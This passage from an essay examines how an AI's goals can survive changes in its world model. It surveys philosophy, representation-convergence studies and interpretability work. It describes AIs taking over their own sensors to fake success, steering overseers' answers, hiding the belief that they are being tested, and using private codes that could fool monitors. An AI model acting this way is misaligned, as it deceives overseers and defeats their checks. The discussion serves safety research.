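Parfit replied that the principle applies only where the connection between the facts is conceptual. Someone who knows that several trees grow together on a hill, and then hears that there is a copse there, learns only a word. But nobody could work out everything important about a person from the movements of particles and a knowledge of English. Hidalgo (2024) argues in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* that this reply does not save Parfit's own conclusion about personal identity. Parfit rejected souls partly for lack of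 evidence, so the connection between a person and their body and mind isn't purely conceptual either.

Parfit's restriction is still useful for translating goals. Nobody could discover that heat is random motion by thinking about what the words mean, so his principle gives no reason to stop valuing warmth. The principle does apply to the last step of the argument about chimpanzees. Whether a chimpanzee is in pain is a question about the world, and Parfit insists that such questions are never merely verbal. But once people know what chimpanzees can feel and do, calling them "persons" adds nothing that could matter. A designer who accepted this would replace "person" in the goal with the relevant capacities. Somebody would then have to decide how much each capacity counts, which is harder than deciding whether chimpanzees are persons but makes the value judgment explicit.

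### Wei Dai's doubts

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2012) doubts that people can count on a successful rescue. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The input no longer includes any coins, so the robot crashes.

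Dai argues that human values also depend on a simple model, which divides the world into oneself, other people and inert matter. In that model pain is like a label attached to a person, and physics contains no such labels. People avoid the robot's fate by keeping this everyday model and consulting physics when it is useful. Dai considers this rather clever, since nobody has to specify which movements of particles constitute pain. But it may stop working if people can one day run huge numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

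Dai also takes little comfort from the fact that people recover from losing their religion, because a world of people and matter is quite similar with or without God, and neither version is much like a world of particles. One reader replied that learning that something is unreal should be harder than learning that something real isn't fundamental. Caloric, for example, turned out not to exist, while warmth turned out to be real but not fundamental. This distinction is encouraging for values such as friendship, but it helps less with group minds, where people may not be able to say how many friends they have.

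Dai raises the possibility that the problem has no solution. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so a method for translating values must be principled enough to satisfy them. Evolution put human world models together so haphazardly that there may be no such method, in which case despair would be legitimate. Another reader objected that the problem seems to have too many solutions, but the worry remains because Dai wants a principled way to choose among them.

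A stronger reply uses Yudkowsky's point about heat. Giving every state the same value is also a way of translating a goal, so it needs a reason as much as any other. If no principle favours any translation, none favours that one. Dai could accept this, because *Ontological Crisis in Humans* defends the feeling of angst and does not recommend valuing nothing. Someone who has to choose can choose sensibly and still regret not having better grounds.

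In a later post, *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai adds that human values are incomplete even in everyday terms. Dai can only say "I don't know" when asked to weigh harms to an unimaginably large number of people, and some people may give an answer close to random. A perfectly faithful translation would reproduce these gaps, because filling them would add something new.

Dai ended the earlier post by hoping for a general algorithm that could take an agent from any ontology to any other. A reader of the later post sketched one. The agent considers a set of scenarios, gives each a weight w for its importance, and measures the loss L, which is how wrong the new way of choosing looks by the standards of the old. It accepts some loss in return for simplicity. One way to write this is that the agent minimises

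Σ wᵢLᵢ + λK,

where K is the complexity of the new rule and λ says how much simplicity is worth. Suppose that dropping chillies from "warmth" causes a weighted loss of 0.1 and reduces K by 1. The agent should drop them if λ is more than 0.1 and keep them if it is less. Nothing in the proposal says what λ should be. The rule would also preserve choices that rested on mistakes, such as a caloric enthusiast's indifference to lighting fires, unless someone gave those scenarios a low weight.

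### Revising a concept for the same purpose

Philosophers who practise conceptual engineering assess concepts and deliberately revise them. A common objection is that a large enough revision changes the subject. One reply is that the subject stays the same if the new concept serves the same purpose as the old one. This test is attractive for goals because it explains why the agent in the sickroom should open a window.

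The test is harder to apply to the concept of free will. *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will* (McCormick 2022) discusses Shaun Nichols's view that people wrongly believe nothing determines their choices. Under one convention, "free will" means whatever fits that belief and so refers to nothing, while under another it means whatever ability people have been talking about all along and may refer to something real, such as the ability to respond to reasons. Nichols holds that neither convention is a mistake and that practical interests can decide between them. Gregg Caruso argues instead that the term fails to refer under either convention because something went wrong when people first introduced it.

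McCormick observes that those who would abandon the concept often want to avoid harming people who don't deserve it, while those who would keep it are often thinking of victims. McCormick argues that victims' concerns should come first. The concept has had more than one purpose, and these now conflict, so appealing to its purpose doesn't settle whether to keep it. But both sides give reasons that could change someone's mind.

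The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Nichols's *Bound* objects that his flexibility about the term "free will" affects how people talk more than how they live. Nichols defends blame and moral anger whichever convention people use. Humans can be relaxed about the wording because their practices don't depend on a single word, but an AI's behavior might. An AI instructed to punish only those who acted of their own free will would punish nobody under one convention and many people under the other.

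A purpose can also depend on concepts from the old ontology. If people once punished wrongdoers to cleanse their souls, someone who no longer believes in souls has to translate the purpose as well as the concept. The process can stop at a purpose that both ontologies can express, such as being able to breathe. If only a local cluster of terms resists translation, as weak incommensurability implies, such a purpose will usually exist.

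### Open but not arbitrary

One could object that any underdetermined translation is arbitrary. If a reason favours one candidate, the agent can add that reason to its requirements, which then determine the translation. If no reason favours any candidate, the choice is arbitrary.

This overlooks how people arrive at the list. They often discover further requirements only when a case forces them to choose. The programmers who wanted diamonds to last forever had no reason to mention radioactivity until they heard of carbon-14.

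A good test comes from one of Dai's readers, who asked what someone who believes in equal votes should do when people can copy themselves. Suppose a town has 100 voters, 60 who want a road and 40 who want a park. The night before the vote, one of the park's supporters makes 30 copies of themselves. If every copy votes, the park wins 70 to 60.

"One person, one vote" doesn't settle whether the copies count, but the reasons for having the rule help. The rule stops people from acquiring extra influence, so copies made overnight should not vote. It also protects those who have to live with the result, so copies who have led separate lives for twenty years should. The town needs a cut-off somewhere in between, and there may be no reason to prefer five years to six. Similarly, choosing a voting age of eighteen over nineteen is nearly arbitrary, but choosing eighteen over three is not.

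"Underdetermined but not arbitrary" is therefore a stable description of many translations, provided it allows for some choices that really are arbitrary. It won't satisfy people like Dai, who hope for a single method that works for every ontology. The result also depends on who is choosing, because people with different values will find different reasons persuasive, as they do about free will. And an arbitrary cut-off is harmless only while nobody is trying to exploit it. If the town settles on five years, for example, anyone who badly wants a park has a reason to start making copies now.

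## Evidence on whether the concepts in human goals survive

How much people would have to decide after an ontological crisis depends on which concepts fail to translate. If incommensurability is local, an AI might replace its theory of physics and still have clear counterparts for nearly everything people care about. But the concepts that fail to translate could also be exactly the ones that human goals use. Researchers disagree about which is more likely. They now have some evidence, but nearly all of it comes from comparing different models rather than observing one model as it changes.

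### Electrons and "easy to understand"

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads many kinds of learning system to roughly the same high-level concepts. If this is true, an AI that had never read about trees would probably still arrive at something like the concept of a tree. The natural latent theorems are an attempt to prove a precise version of the hypothesis.

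In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI to this hypothesis. He expects most human concepts to translate faithfully into the ontology of a strong AI. He assigns a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent to the opposite view, which he takes to be Yudkowsky's.

Wentworth describes an extreme case in which human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. Designers then could not give the AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions as people meant them. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would apply its own concept of "humans", and might replace people with something that fitted the concept but needed fewer resources. He thinks a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate in that case.

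He calls this oversimplified. In such a world, he would expect the translation to exist but be very long, so designers would need great precision to instil it. The natural latent theorems don't rule this out, because a map φ they guarantee could still be too complicated for anyone to specify.

Yudkowsky's reply, in the comments on the post, is milder than the view Wentworth attributes to him. In 2022 he wrote that the contents of GPT-3 were very likely "incredibly alien", but in the reply he says it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and a much worse one for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internals of whoever uses them. He considers human values heavily reflective. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand", which, when applied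 to a proof, depends on the reader's mind as well as on the proof. An AI that has no such thing as effort might sort problems quite differently.

Other readers tried to work out which concepts are reflective. One list classed "appealing" and "easy to understand" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Someone objected that marriage does depend on who is judging. After a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say that a couple were never married, while their friends say they were. Another reader pointed out that people want to be happy, to avoid pain and to have some control over their own futures, all of which involve human internals. A robot's goal of having as little blue in the universe as possible doesn't involve the robot's internals in this way.

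However, a concept can depend on human internals without being hard for an AI to learn. Pain depends on facts about nervous systems, and an AI can study those from outside. One reader argued, much as Jilk did, that an AI has to represent people's values to predict what they do. Wentworth later similarly suggested that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that predicts humans, even one that never applies it to itself.

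This is convincing for goals that name a human state, such as pain, but less so for concepts that people apply by consulting their own reactions. To decide whether an unfamiliar way of life is appealing, people imagine living it. An AI would have to predict their reaction instead, and its prediction might depend on whether it used what people say, what they do, or what they would say after long reflection.

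Yudkowsky also suspected that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether machine learning can direct an AI at any chosen goal, even when a good mapping exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed on this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either. The difficulty of directing an AI at a goal would remain even if every human concept had an exact translation.

Their disagreement makes it important to know what kind of concept an experiment tested. Predictive concepts help an agent forecast what will happen, while evaluative ones help it rank outcomes as better or worse. Far more of the evidence concerns predictive concepts.

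### Do networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. The main evidence was that the representations of vision and language models became more similar as the models improved.

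To measure this, researchers give a vision model some photographs and a language model the matching captions. Each network turns each input into a vector, a long list of numbers. One measure, neighbour overlap, takes the ten photographs closest to a given photograph and the ten captions closest to its caption, and counts how many of those captions belong to those photographs. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the items.

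Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test on 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They found two reasons why large models can look similar by chance. The first is that longer vectors raise the CKA score even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its chance level is about 1 per cent (10/1,023) whatever the length of the vectors.

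Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances to match well by coincidence.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their photographs, and recalculated the best match many times. They then found the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score s so that this threshold counted as zero:

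s′ = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.14.

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As capability increased, models became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

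Others dispute how much the correction shows. Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, which would leave global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no agreement on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation, and proposes studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

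Some of the similarity may also come from the networks' architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between untrained networks with random weights. It concludes that the similarity left after training reflects shared architecture and data rather than a common model of reality.

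That inference is a little hasty. Untrained networks may resemble each other because they pass their inputs on almost unchanged, while trained ones may resemble each other in something they have learned. It is more worrying for goals that the paper also found the convergence to be concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision, and strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that concepts match less well the closer they come to action. There is less evidence about models that have to predict the effects of an agent's actions, as de Blanc's do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes extending the hypothesis to such models as largely unexplored.

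All of this work concerns predictive concepts. If two models share only neighbourhoods, goals that depend on sorting things should carry over better than goals that depend on amounts. Suppose an old model places terriers close to spaniels and far from wolves, and a new model keeps that order but moves wolves almost as close as spaniels. An agent that feeds whichever of the two is more like a terrier will choose spaniels under either model, but an agent that divides food between them in proportion to similarity will give wolves much more under the new model.

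A translation can preserve every place's neighbours and still be wrong. On the ring of identical places, all four maps do this, but three of them send the agent to the wrong place.

### Translating without a dictionary

A harder test is to translate between two models from their structure alone, as de Blanc wanted an agent to do. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that similar texts end up close together. Different models use incompatible vectors, and converting between them usually requires examples of the same text in both.

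Their program, vec2vec, has no such examples. It receives a million vectors from each model, made from two sets of texts with no overlap, and learns a map in each direction. Training favours maps whose outputs another network cannot distinguish from real vectors. It also penalises maps that distort the similarities between texts, or that fail to return a vector to its starting point when it is mapped there and back. De Blanc's score likewise used two maps and no dictionary.

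To test the maps, Jha and colleagues translated the vector for a text and looked for the closest match among 8,192 vectors from the other model. For questions and answers from Wikipedia, the kind of text used in training, the closest vector belonged to the same text 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models. When the models had different architectures, comparing the untranslated vectors did no better than guessing.

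This is strong evidence that structure can identify a great many predictive concepts. Language evidently has few symmetries like those of the ring. But the results on unfamiliar texts varied enormously, as two of the pairs show:

| Models and measure | Wikipedia | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5, cosine similarity | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GTR to E5, right text closest | 84% | 53% | 1% |
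| Stella to GTE, cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Stella to GTE, right text closest | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For GTR and E5 it hardly changed between Wikipedia and the medical records, yet the program went from usually finding the right text to almost never finding it. This is probably because medical records resemble one another, so a translation can be close to the right record but even closer to many wrong ones. On average, the right record ranked about 1,414th out of 8,192. An agent with a goal about one particular patient would have lost track of that patient, and nobody could have detected this from the average similarity.

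The perfect scores for Stella and GTE are weaker evidence than they seem, because both models build on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors for the Wikipedia texts matched perfectly without any translation.

Results were also weaker for CLIP, a model that learned partly from images. Translations into CLIP identified the right text 0 to 35 per cent of the time, though one translation out of it reached 72 per cent. The amount of data mattered too. For one pair of models, using 50,000 vectors from one model instead of a million lowered the success rate from 92 to 81 per cent, and using only 10,000 lowered it to 1 per cent.

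Jha and colleagues see their results as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, in which a universal structure exists and a program can learn it. They note that the translated medical vectors still conveyed concepts such as "alveolar periostitis", a disease that never appears in the training texts. But their models all learned from human writing or captions. After a scientific revolution, an agent's new ontology might differ from its old one far more than these models differ from one another. The agent would, however, have paired examples from its saved records, an advantage that vec2vec lacks.

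### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from its network and looked for ones that were new to human chess but that another player could learn. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four got better at solving such positions.

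So people can learn at least some concepts that a machine discovered on its own, which counts against the view that such concepts must be wholly alien. But the study had only four players, and practice may explain part of their improvement. Schut and colleagues also selected teachable concepts, so the study can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

Chess players use these concepts to judge positions, but for the purposes of goals the concepts are predictive, because a good position is one that tends to lead to a win. AlphaZero and the grandmasters also started with the same board, rules and definition of winning, whereas with human values the equivalent of that definition is in question.

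### Moral concepts in language models

Studies of moral concepts come closer to what people want from AI. Many use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into pairs such as care and harm. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined how 23 language models represent five of these pairs. For each model, it compared a prototype vector for the virtue with one for the vice. A cosine similarity of −1 would mean the model represents them as exact opposites.

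| Pair | Average similarity | Models with a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Authority–subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care–harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness–cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty–betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity–degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

The study interprets the positive values as a failure to separate virtue from vice. An AI that could not tell care from harm would be dangerous, but positive values don't establish that failure, because two vectors can have a high cosine similarity and still be easy to distinguish. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8, but their second components have opposite signs. Caring for someone and hurting them have a lot in common, including a person whose welfare is at stake, and that may account for much of the overlap.

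Earlier work supports this reading. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers could recover moral foundations from the models' internal activity with a simple linear readout, especially in the middle layers. It therefore seems that a translation map could find the distinction between care and harm. The overlap could still lead a system that judges new cases by their overall resemblance to old ones to mistake a new kind of harm for a kindness.

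Another way to test moral concepts is to compare models' moral judgments with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gave four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, 30 moral scenarios, and their ratings closely matched people's. The agreement dropped when the researchers made small wording changes that altered the meaning. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral.

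These models are several generations old, and current ones may well handle that example. The design is still useful as a way to find cases where two versions of a concept give different answers. On the original scenarios, a model that had learned what people think is moral would score about the same as one that had learned which phrases go with approval.

The gap between giving the same answers and having the same concept also appears outside morality. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed fairly well with people's judgements of sentences. They agreed much less with the pattern of similarities behind those judgements, and much less than people agreed with one another.

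Many moral questions also have no single human answer to match. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) therefore compares the proportion of people who find an action acceptable with the proportion of a model's answers that do. Suppose 60% of people accept an action and a model accepts it in 95% of its answers. The majority verdicts are the same, but the proportions differ by 0.35. An AI that carried over only the majority verdict would treat a divisive question as nearly settled.

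These studies all concern evaluative concepts, but they mostly test the predictive task of reproducing human judgements. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also cites a study in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A system that represents morality as a fact about what different people say would do the same.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that an AI can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but argues that current AIs have to understand such concepts early in their development, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motivations. This is plausible, but the comparisons of vectors and verdicts cannot confirm it. Experiments on how alignment training generalises provide better evidence.

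### Putting internal activity into words

If an AI's concepts were thoroughly alien, people would have trouble describing its internal states in a human language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested how well English can describe a language model's internal activity. They trained one copy of the model to put the activity into words and a second copy to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it resembles the round trips in vec2vec, except that the intermediate step is readable text.

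The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, but they became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models tested. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods.

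The last result bears on Yudkowsky's argument, since a belief that one is being tested is partly a belief about oneself. English could express that belief well enough for auditors to use. But this is one belief, in a model that learned from a great deal of human writing about people being tested. The round trip may also be flawed, because the two copies come from the same model and train together, so they could come to use some words as a private code. The reconstruction would then be accurate even though a human reader would misunderstand the text.

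By December 2026 Anthropic was using such methods in monitors for its deployed models, but did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes translating a model's internal activity into text as increasingly tractable, whereas a complete account of its mechanisms has proved difficult. Monitoring internal activity matters more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way.

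This is encouraging mainly for predictive concepts, and for beliefs in general. A rough description is enough for a monitor to recognise that a model is thinking about deception, but a translated goal has to meet a higher standard because it also has to withstand strong optimisation.

### Following a goal through a change of model

These experiments compare existing models, most of which learned from human data. None of them gives a system a goal, changes the system's ontology and then checks what happened to the goal. High similarity between two models makes it more likely that a translation map exists, but it does not show that an upgraded agent would find or use it.

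There appears to be no published experiment on whether a goal survives in a learned world model. The closest is de Blanc's corridor, whose two models have only nine places in total. A better test would be feasible with a simulated world and an agent that has never seen human text, so that it could not borrow human concepts.

Suppose the agent first learns in a region where gravity is the same everywhere, so blocks with more mass always weigh more. The experimenters use labelled examples to teach it to put a heavy block at every station. In half of the runs the blocks are meant to hold down lids, which takes weight, and in the other half they are meant to slow runaway carts, which takes mass. The labels are identical in both halves, but the experimenters record the purpose of each run.

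The agent then gains access to regions where gravity is weak, and trains until it predicts events there accurately. At this point the experimenters should check that its ontology really has changed, and that it now represents mass and weight as separate quantities. They can then compare several ways of carrying the goal over:

- leave the old goal attached to the changed network and do nothing else;
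- match the structure of the old and new models, as vec2vec does;
- refit the goal to the agent's saved records;
- let the agent ask about the purpose of the blocks.

The experimenters would score each method separately on familiar blocks, on new blocks where mass and weight give the same answer, and on disputed cases, such as a block that, in weak gravity, could slow a cart but not hold down a lid. A method that failed on familiar blocks would have an engineering fault. If the first three methods failed only on the disputed cases, and asking about the purpose fixed those failures, that would support the view that incommensurability is local and that purposes can settle the questions it leaves open. The experimenters could also let the agent search through increasing numbers of arrangements to see whether stronger optimisation made the mistakes worse.

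Two comparison agents would help researchers interpret the results. One should train for just as long but only in ordinary gravity, because neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones, and that forgetting could look like a failure of translation. The other should learn about both kinds of region from the start, to show how well any agent could do with the same labels.

The same design could test Yudkowsky's prediction about reflective concepts. The experimenters could add a simulated creature and give the agent the goal of bringing the creature puzzles it finds easy. At first the agent would run on the same kind of program as the creature, so it could judge how easy a puzzle is by its own effort in solving it. The upgrade would then replace that program with one that solves puzzles differently. If Yudkowsky is right, "easy" should survive much less well than "heavy", even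 among agents that predict the creature's behaviour as accurately as they predict the blocks. If the agent switched to predicting the creature's effort, that would favour Wentworth's view.

The main limitation is that the experimenters have to design both ontologies to know which cases are disputed. In a real scientific revolution, nobody would know this in advance.

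## What each answer means for teaching values to AI

Designers must give an AI its goal before anyone knows which of the goal's concepts will fail to translate, and each possibility calls for a different precaution. If the goal might have no translation at all, the safest plan is to state it in terms that never change. If it might have several, the AI needs a way to act sensibly before anyone has chosen between them. If one translation is better than the rest, designers need to build an AI that will find it.

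### Goals that never need translating

Terms for the agent's own inputs are the least likely to change. AIXI can switch from classical to quantum physics without redefining its goal, because the goal concerns only the numbers on its reward channel, and both theories predict those.

With such a goal, though, designers can ask only for inputs. Arbital considers an agent of this kind whose goal is to receive webcam pictures of diamonds. Its best plan would be to build a device that takes over the webcam and shows the agent pictures of diamonds, which would create no actual diamonds. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a measuring system is usually much smaller than the thing it measures, so it is easier to take over. In one of its examples, an AI is supposed to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. The sensors might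 fit in a van, while the atmosphere weighs about five million billion tonnes.

Even a sensory goal needs translating when the sensors change. If someone replaces the agent's webcam with two better ones, the agent has to work out which of the new streams of numbers its goal applies to. The natural answer, "whichever shows what the old camera showed", refers to the world outside the agent.

The alternative is to state the goal in terms of the world and never let the agent change its ontology. AIXI-atomic, which could represent only universes of classical atoms, was designed this way and ended up indifferent to ordinary diamonds. Such an agent arguably never has an ontological crisis because, unlike de Blanc's agent, it can't give up its old ontology. It must either describe new evidence in the old terms or grow more and more confused. Its utility function still applies, though perhaps no longer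 to what the designers had in mind.

The objection is correct, and for some goals the confusion does little harm. Suppose an agent that can believe only in corridors with four places is in one with five. It expects to walk from the left end to the right end in three steps, but it needs four. The best explanation available to it may be that its wheels slip on a quarter of its steps. Under that theory, the probability of needing exactly four steps is only 3 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 0.32, yet the agent needs exactly four every time. After ten crossings, the probability of this happening under the theory is about one in 100,000.

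If its goal is to stand at the right end, it still gets there, because its sensors detect the end. If its goal is to stand in the third place from the left, its surest plan is to go to the right end and take one step back. It will then be certain that it is in the third place, although it is in the fourth.

A fixed ontology would also limit an agent long before anyone discovers new physics. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and would keep finding more efficient ways to represent both. An agent that could not revise its categories could not make these improvements. People have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so Arbital recommends designs that don't assume anyone knows the true ontology. Designers who do make that assumption should at least record it prominently.

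### Acting on what the translations share

If a goal has several reasonable translations, the agent can keep all of them and act on whatever they agree about. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues have studied how such disagreements arise, a problem they call model splintering. On their account, every human concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of features that usually occur together, and the concept splinters when they stop doing so. In the talk *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong gives the succession of Aristotelian, Newtonian, relativistic and quantum physics as an example.

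Franklin, Armstrong and colleagues illustrate splintering with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and have the patient out of bed the next day. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

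| Case | Death as the heart stopping | Death as the permanent loss of brain function |
|---|---|---|
| Person who had a fatal heart attack yesterday | dead | dead |
| Patient in the middle of a heart transplant | dead | alive |
| Patient on a ventilator with no brain function | alive | dead |

An AI whose job is to prevent deaths can try to prevent heart attacks without choosing between the two definitions, but it should ask someone about the other two cases. Franklin and colleagues use "concept extrapolation" to mean extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They call this "value extrapolation" when the concept is a goal or a value.

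Heart surgery changed the world, whereas an ontological crisis changes only the agent's account of it. Both affect a goal in much the same way, because definitions that used to pick out the same things no longer do. Designers can prevent the first problem by keeping an agent out of operating theatres, but they can't prevent the second in the same way, because the agent is already in a quantum universe.

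An agent that asked about every disagreement would never finish anything, so it needs a rule for when to ask. One simple rule, which is not in any of these sources, is to find the option with the smallest worst-case loss from a wrong reading, and to ask only if the loss from asking would be smaller still. Suppose the agent that collects mass must choose between a stationary one-kilogram body and a fast body with a rest mass of 0.90 kilograms and a relativistic mass of 1.125 kilograms. If it takes the stationary body and "mass" should have meant relativistic mass, it loses 0.125 kilograms. If it takes the fast body and "mass" should have meant rest mass, it loses 0.10 kilograms. The fast body is therefore the more cautious choice, and asking is worthwhile if the loss from asking is less than 0.10 kilograms. The two losses are comparable because both translations apply the same utility function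 U to their results.

The rule protects only against translations that the agent has considered. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass, and ends up distinguishing white from green. It would have only one reading of "wolf", so a fox in the snow would not prompt it to ask anything. Similarly, a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment. An agent therefore has to search deliberately for other readings that fit the same examples.

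People may also have no answer to give. Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist who was also a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Those loyalties were compatible while Yugoslavia existed, so the person may never have had to rank them. If asked in 1985 which mattered most, the person might have given a confident answer that they would have rejected ten years later. An AI learning values from such a person can put off irreversible decisions, but it can't get a reliable answer just by asking again.

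### Finding the people to ask

An agent can ask its programmers what a term means only if it can still identify them. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent whose instructions define programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but whose new physics contains only quantum fields. Before it can ask the programmers what "carbon" means, it has to work out which quantum fields are the programmers, which is the same kind of translation problem it needed their help to solve.

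Designers could stop this regress by defining the programmers as whoever types at a certain terminal. But this is a sensory definition, with the usual drawback that anyone, including the agent, could take over the terminal.

A commenter on the page thought the regress would not arise for an agent that had learned what a programmer is, because it could relearn the concept by the same method under the new physics. Six months later the commenter still thought this was a serious objection, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently.

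The regress is also easier to stop than it looks, because the agent's translation of "programmer" only has to be good enough to get a question to the right person. The agent might define programmers as certain bodies, certain minds or the holders of certain jobs, and all three definitions would lead it to the same person. That would no longer be true if the programmer had retired or made a digital copy of themselves. The agent should therefore ask the original programmer, while they are still around, whom to consult in such cases.

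A harder problem is that the agent may prefer one answer to another. The mass collector can reach far higher scores if "mass" means relativistic mass, so a badly designed agent might phrase its question to get that answer. It might also choose the reading of "programmer" that picks out the person most likely to give that answer. Arbital lists this as a research topic and suggests showing that an agent will treat the boundaries of its concepts as a historical fact it can't influence. This would work well for "water", where people's past usage settles nearly everything, but it helps less with "mass", because past usage left the boundary open and the answer depends partly on what people decide next.

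### Writing or learning the rule for translation

Designers who think one translation is best could write a rule for finding it. Arbital suggests limiting the agent to hypotheses in a rich language of objects, causes and categories that people know how to search. The agent's best model of the world might then include diamond as, say, category 803,844. A program could find the carbon atoms in diamond by looking for things made of six smaller things of one kind, six of a second and six of a third. Each carbon atom would also have to be bound to four others like it in a tetrahedron. The agent would run the search again whenever its ontology changed.

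The example shows how easily a description can be too narrow. This one counts electrons, protons and neutrons, so it fits only carbon-12. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron. The chance that an atom and its four neighbours all fit the description is therefore 0.989⁵, or about 95 per cent. The agent would overlook roughly a twentieth of an ordinary diamond, even though the whole diamond looks normal.

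The agent could instead learn from the ways people have reinterpreted their own concepts. Franklin and colleagues note that much of the legal work of parliaments is clarifying concepts for new situations, and that dictionaries regularly update their definitions. The history of "death" would be a useful example, because people stopped defining death by the loss of a heartbeat but kept the permanent loss of the person, which was why they cared about it. An agent that had studied many such cases might learn to identify a definition's purpose before extending it to something new.

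Such a record would contain mostly revisions that people eventually accepted, and few of them came after a change as deep as the one from classical to quantum physics. The agent would also learn from it what people did, which is not always what they should have done.

### Utilities for events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues against the usual assumption that a utility function takes a complete physical description of the world as its input. Under that assumption, if the world consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. When the agent's theory of physics changes, someone has to build a new detector.

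Demski would rather assign utilities to events, which are things the agent can have beliefs about, such as "the room is comfortable". This draws on a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Events can combine through "and", "or" and "not", but there need not be any complete worlds beneath them. Tables and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from what it senses. The textbook chapter *Risk* states the theory's main rule for two events A and B that cannot both happen:

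U(A or B) = U(A) · P(A | A or B) + U(B) · P(B | A or B).

The value of "A or B" is the average of the two values, weighted by how likely each event is if one of them happens.

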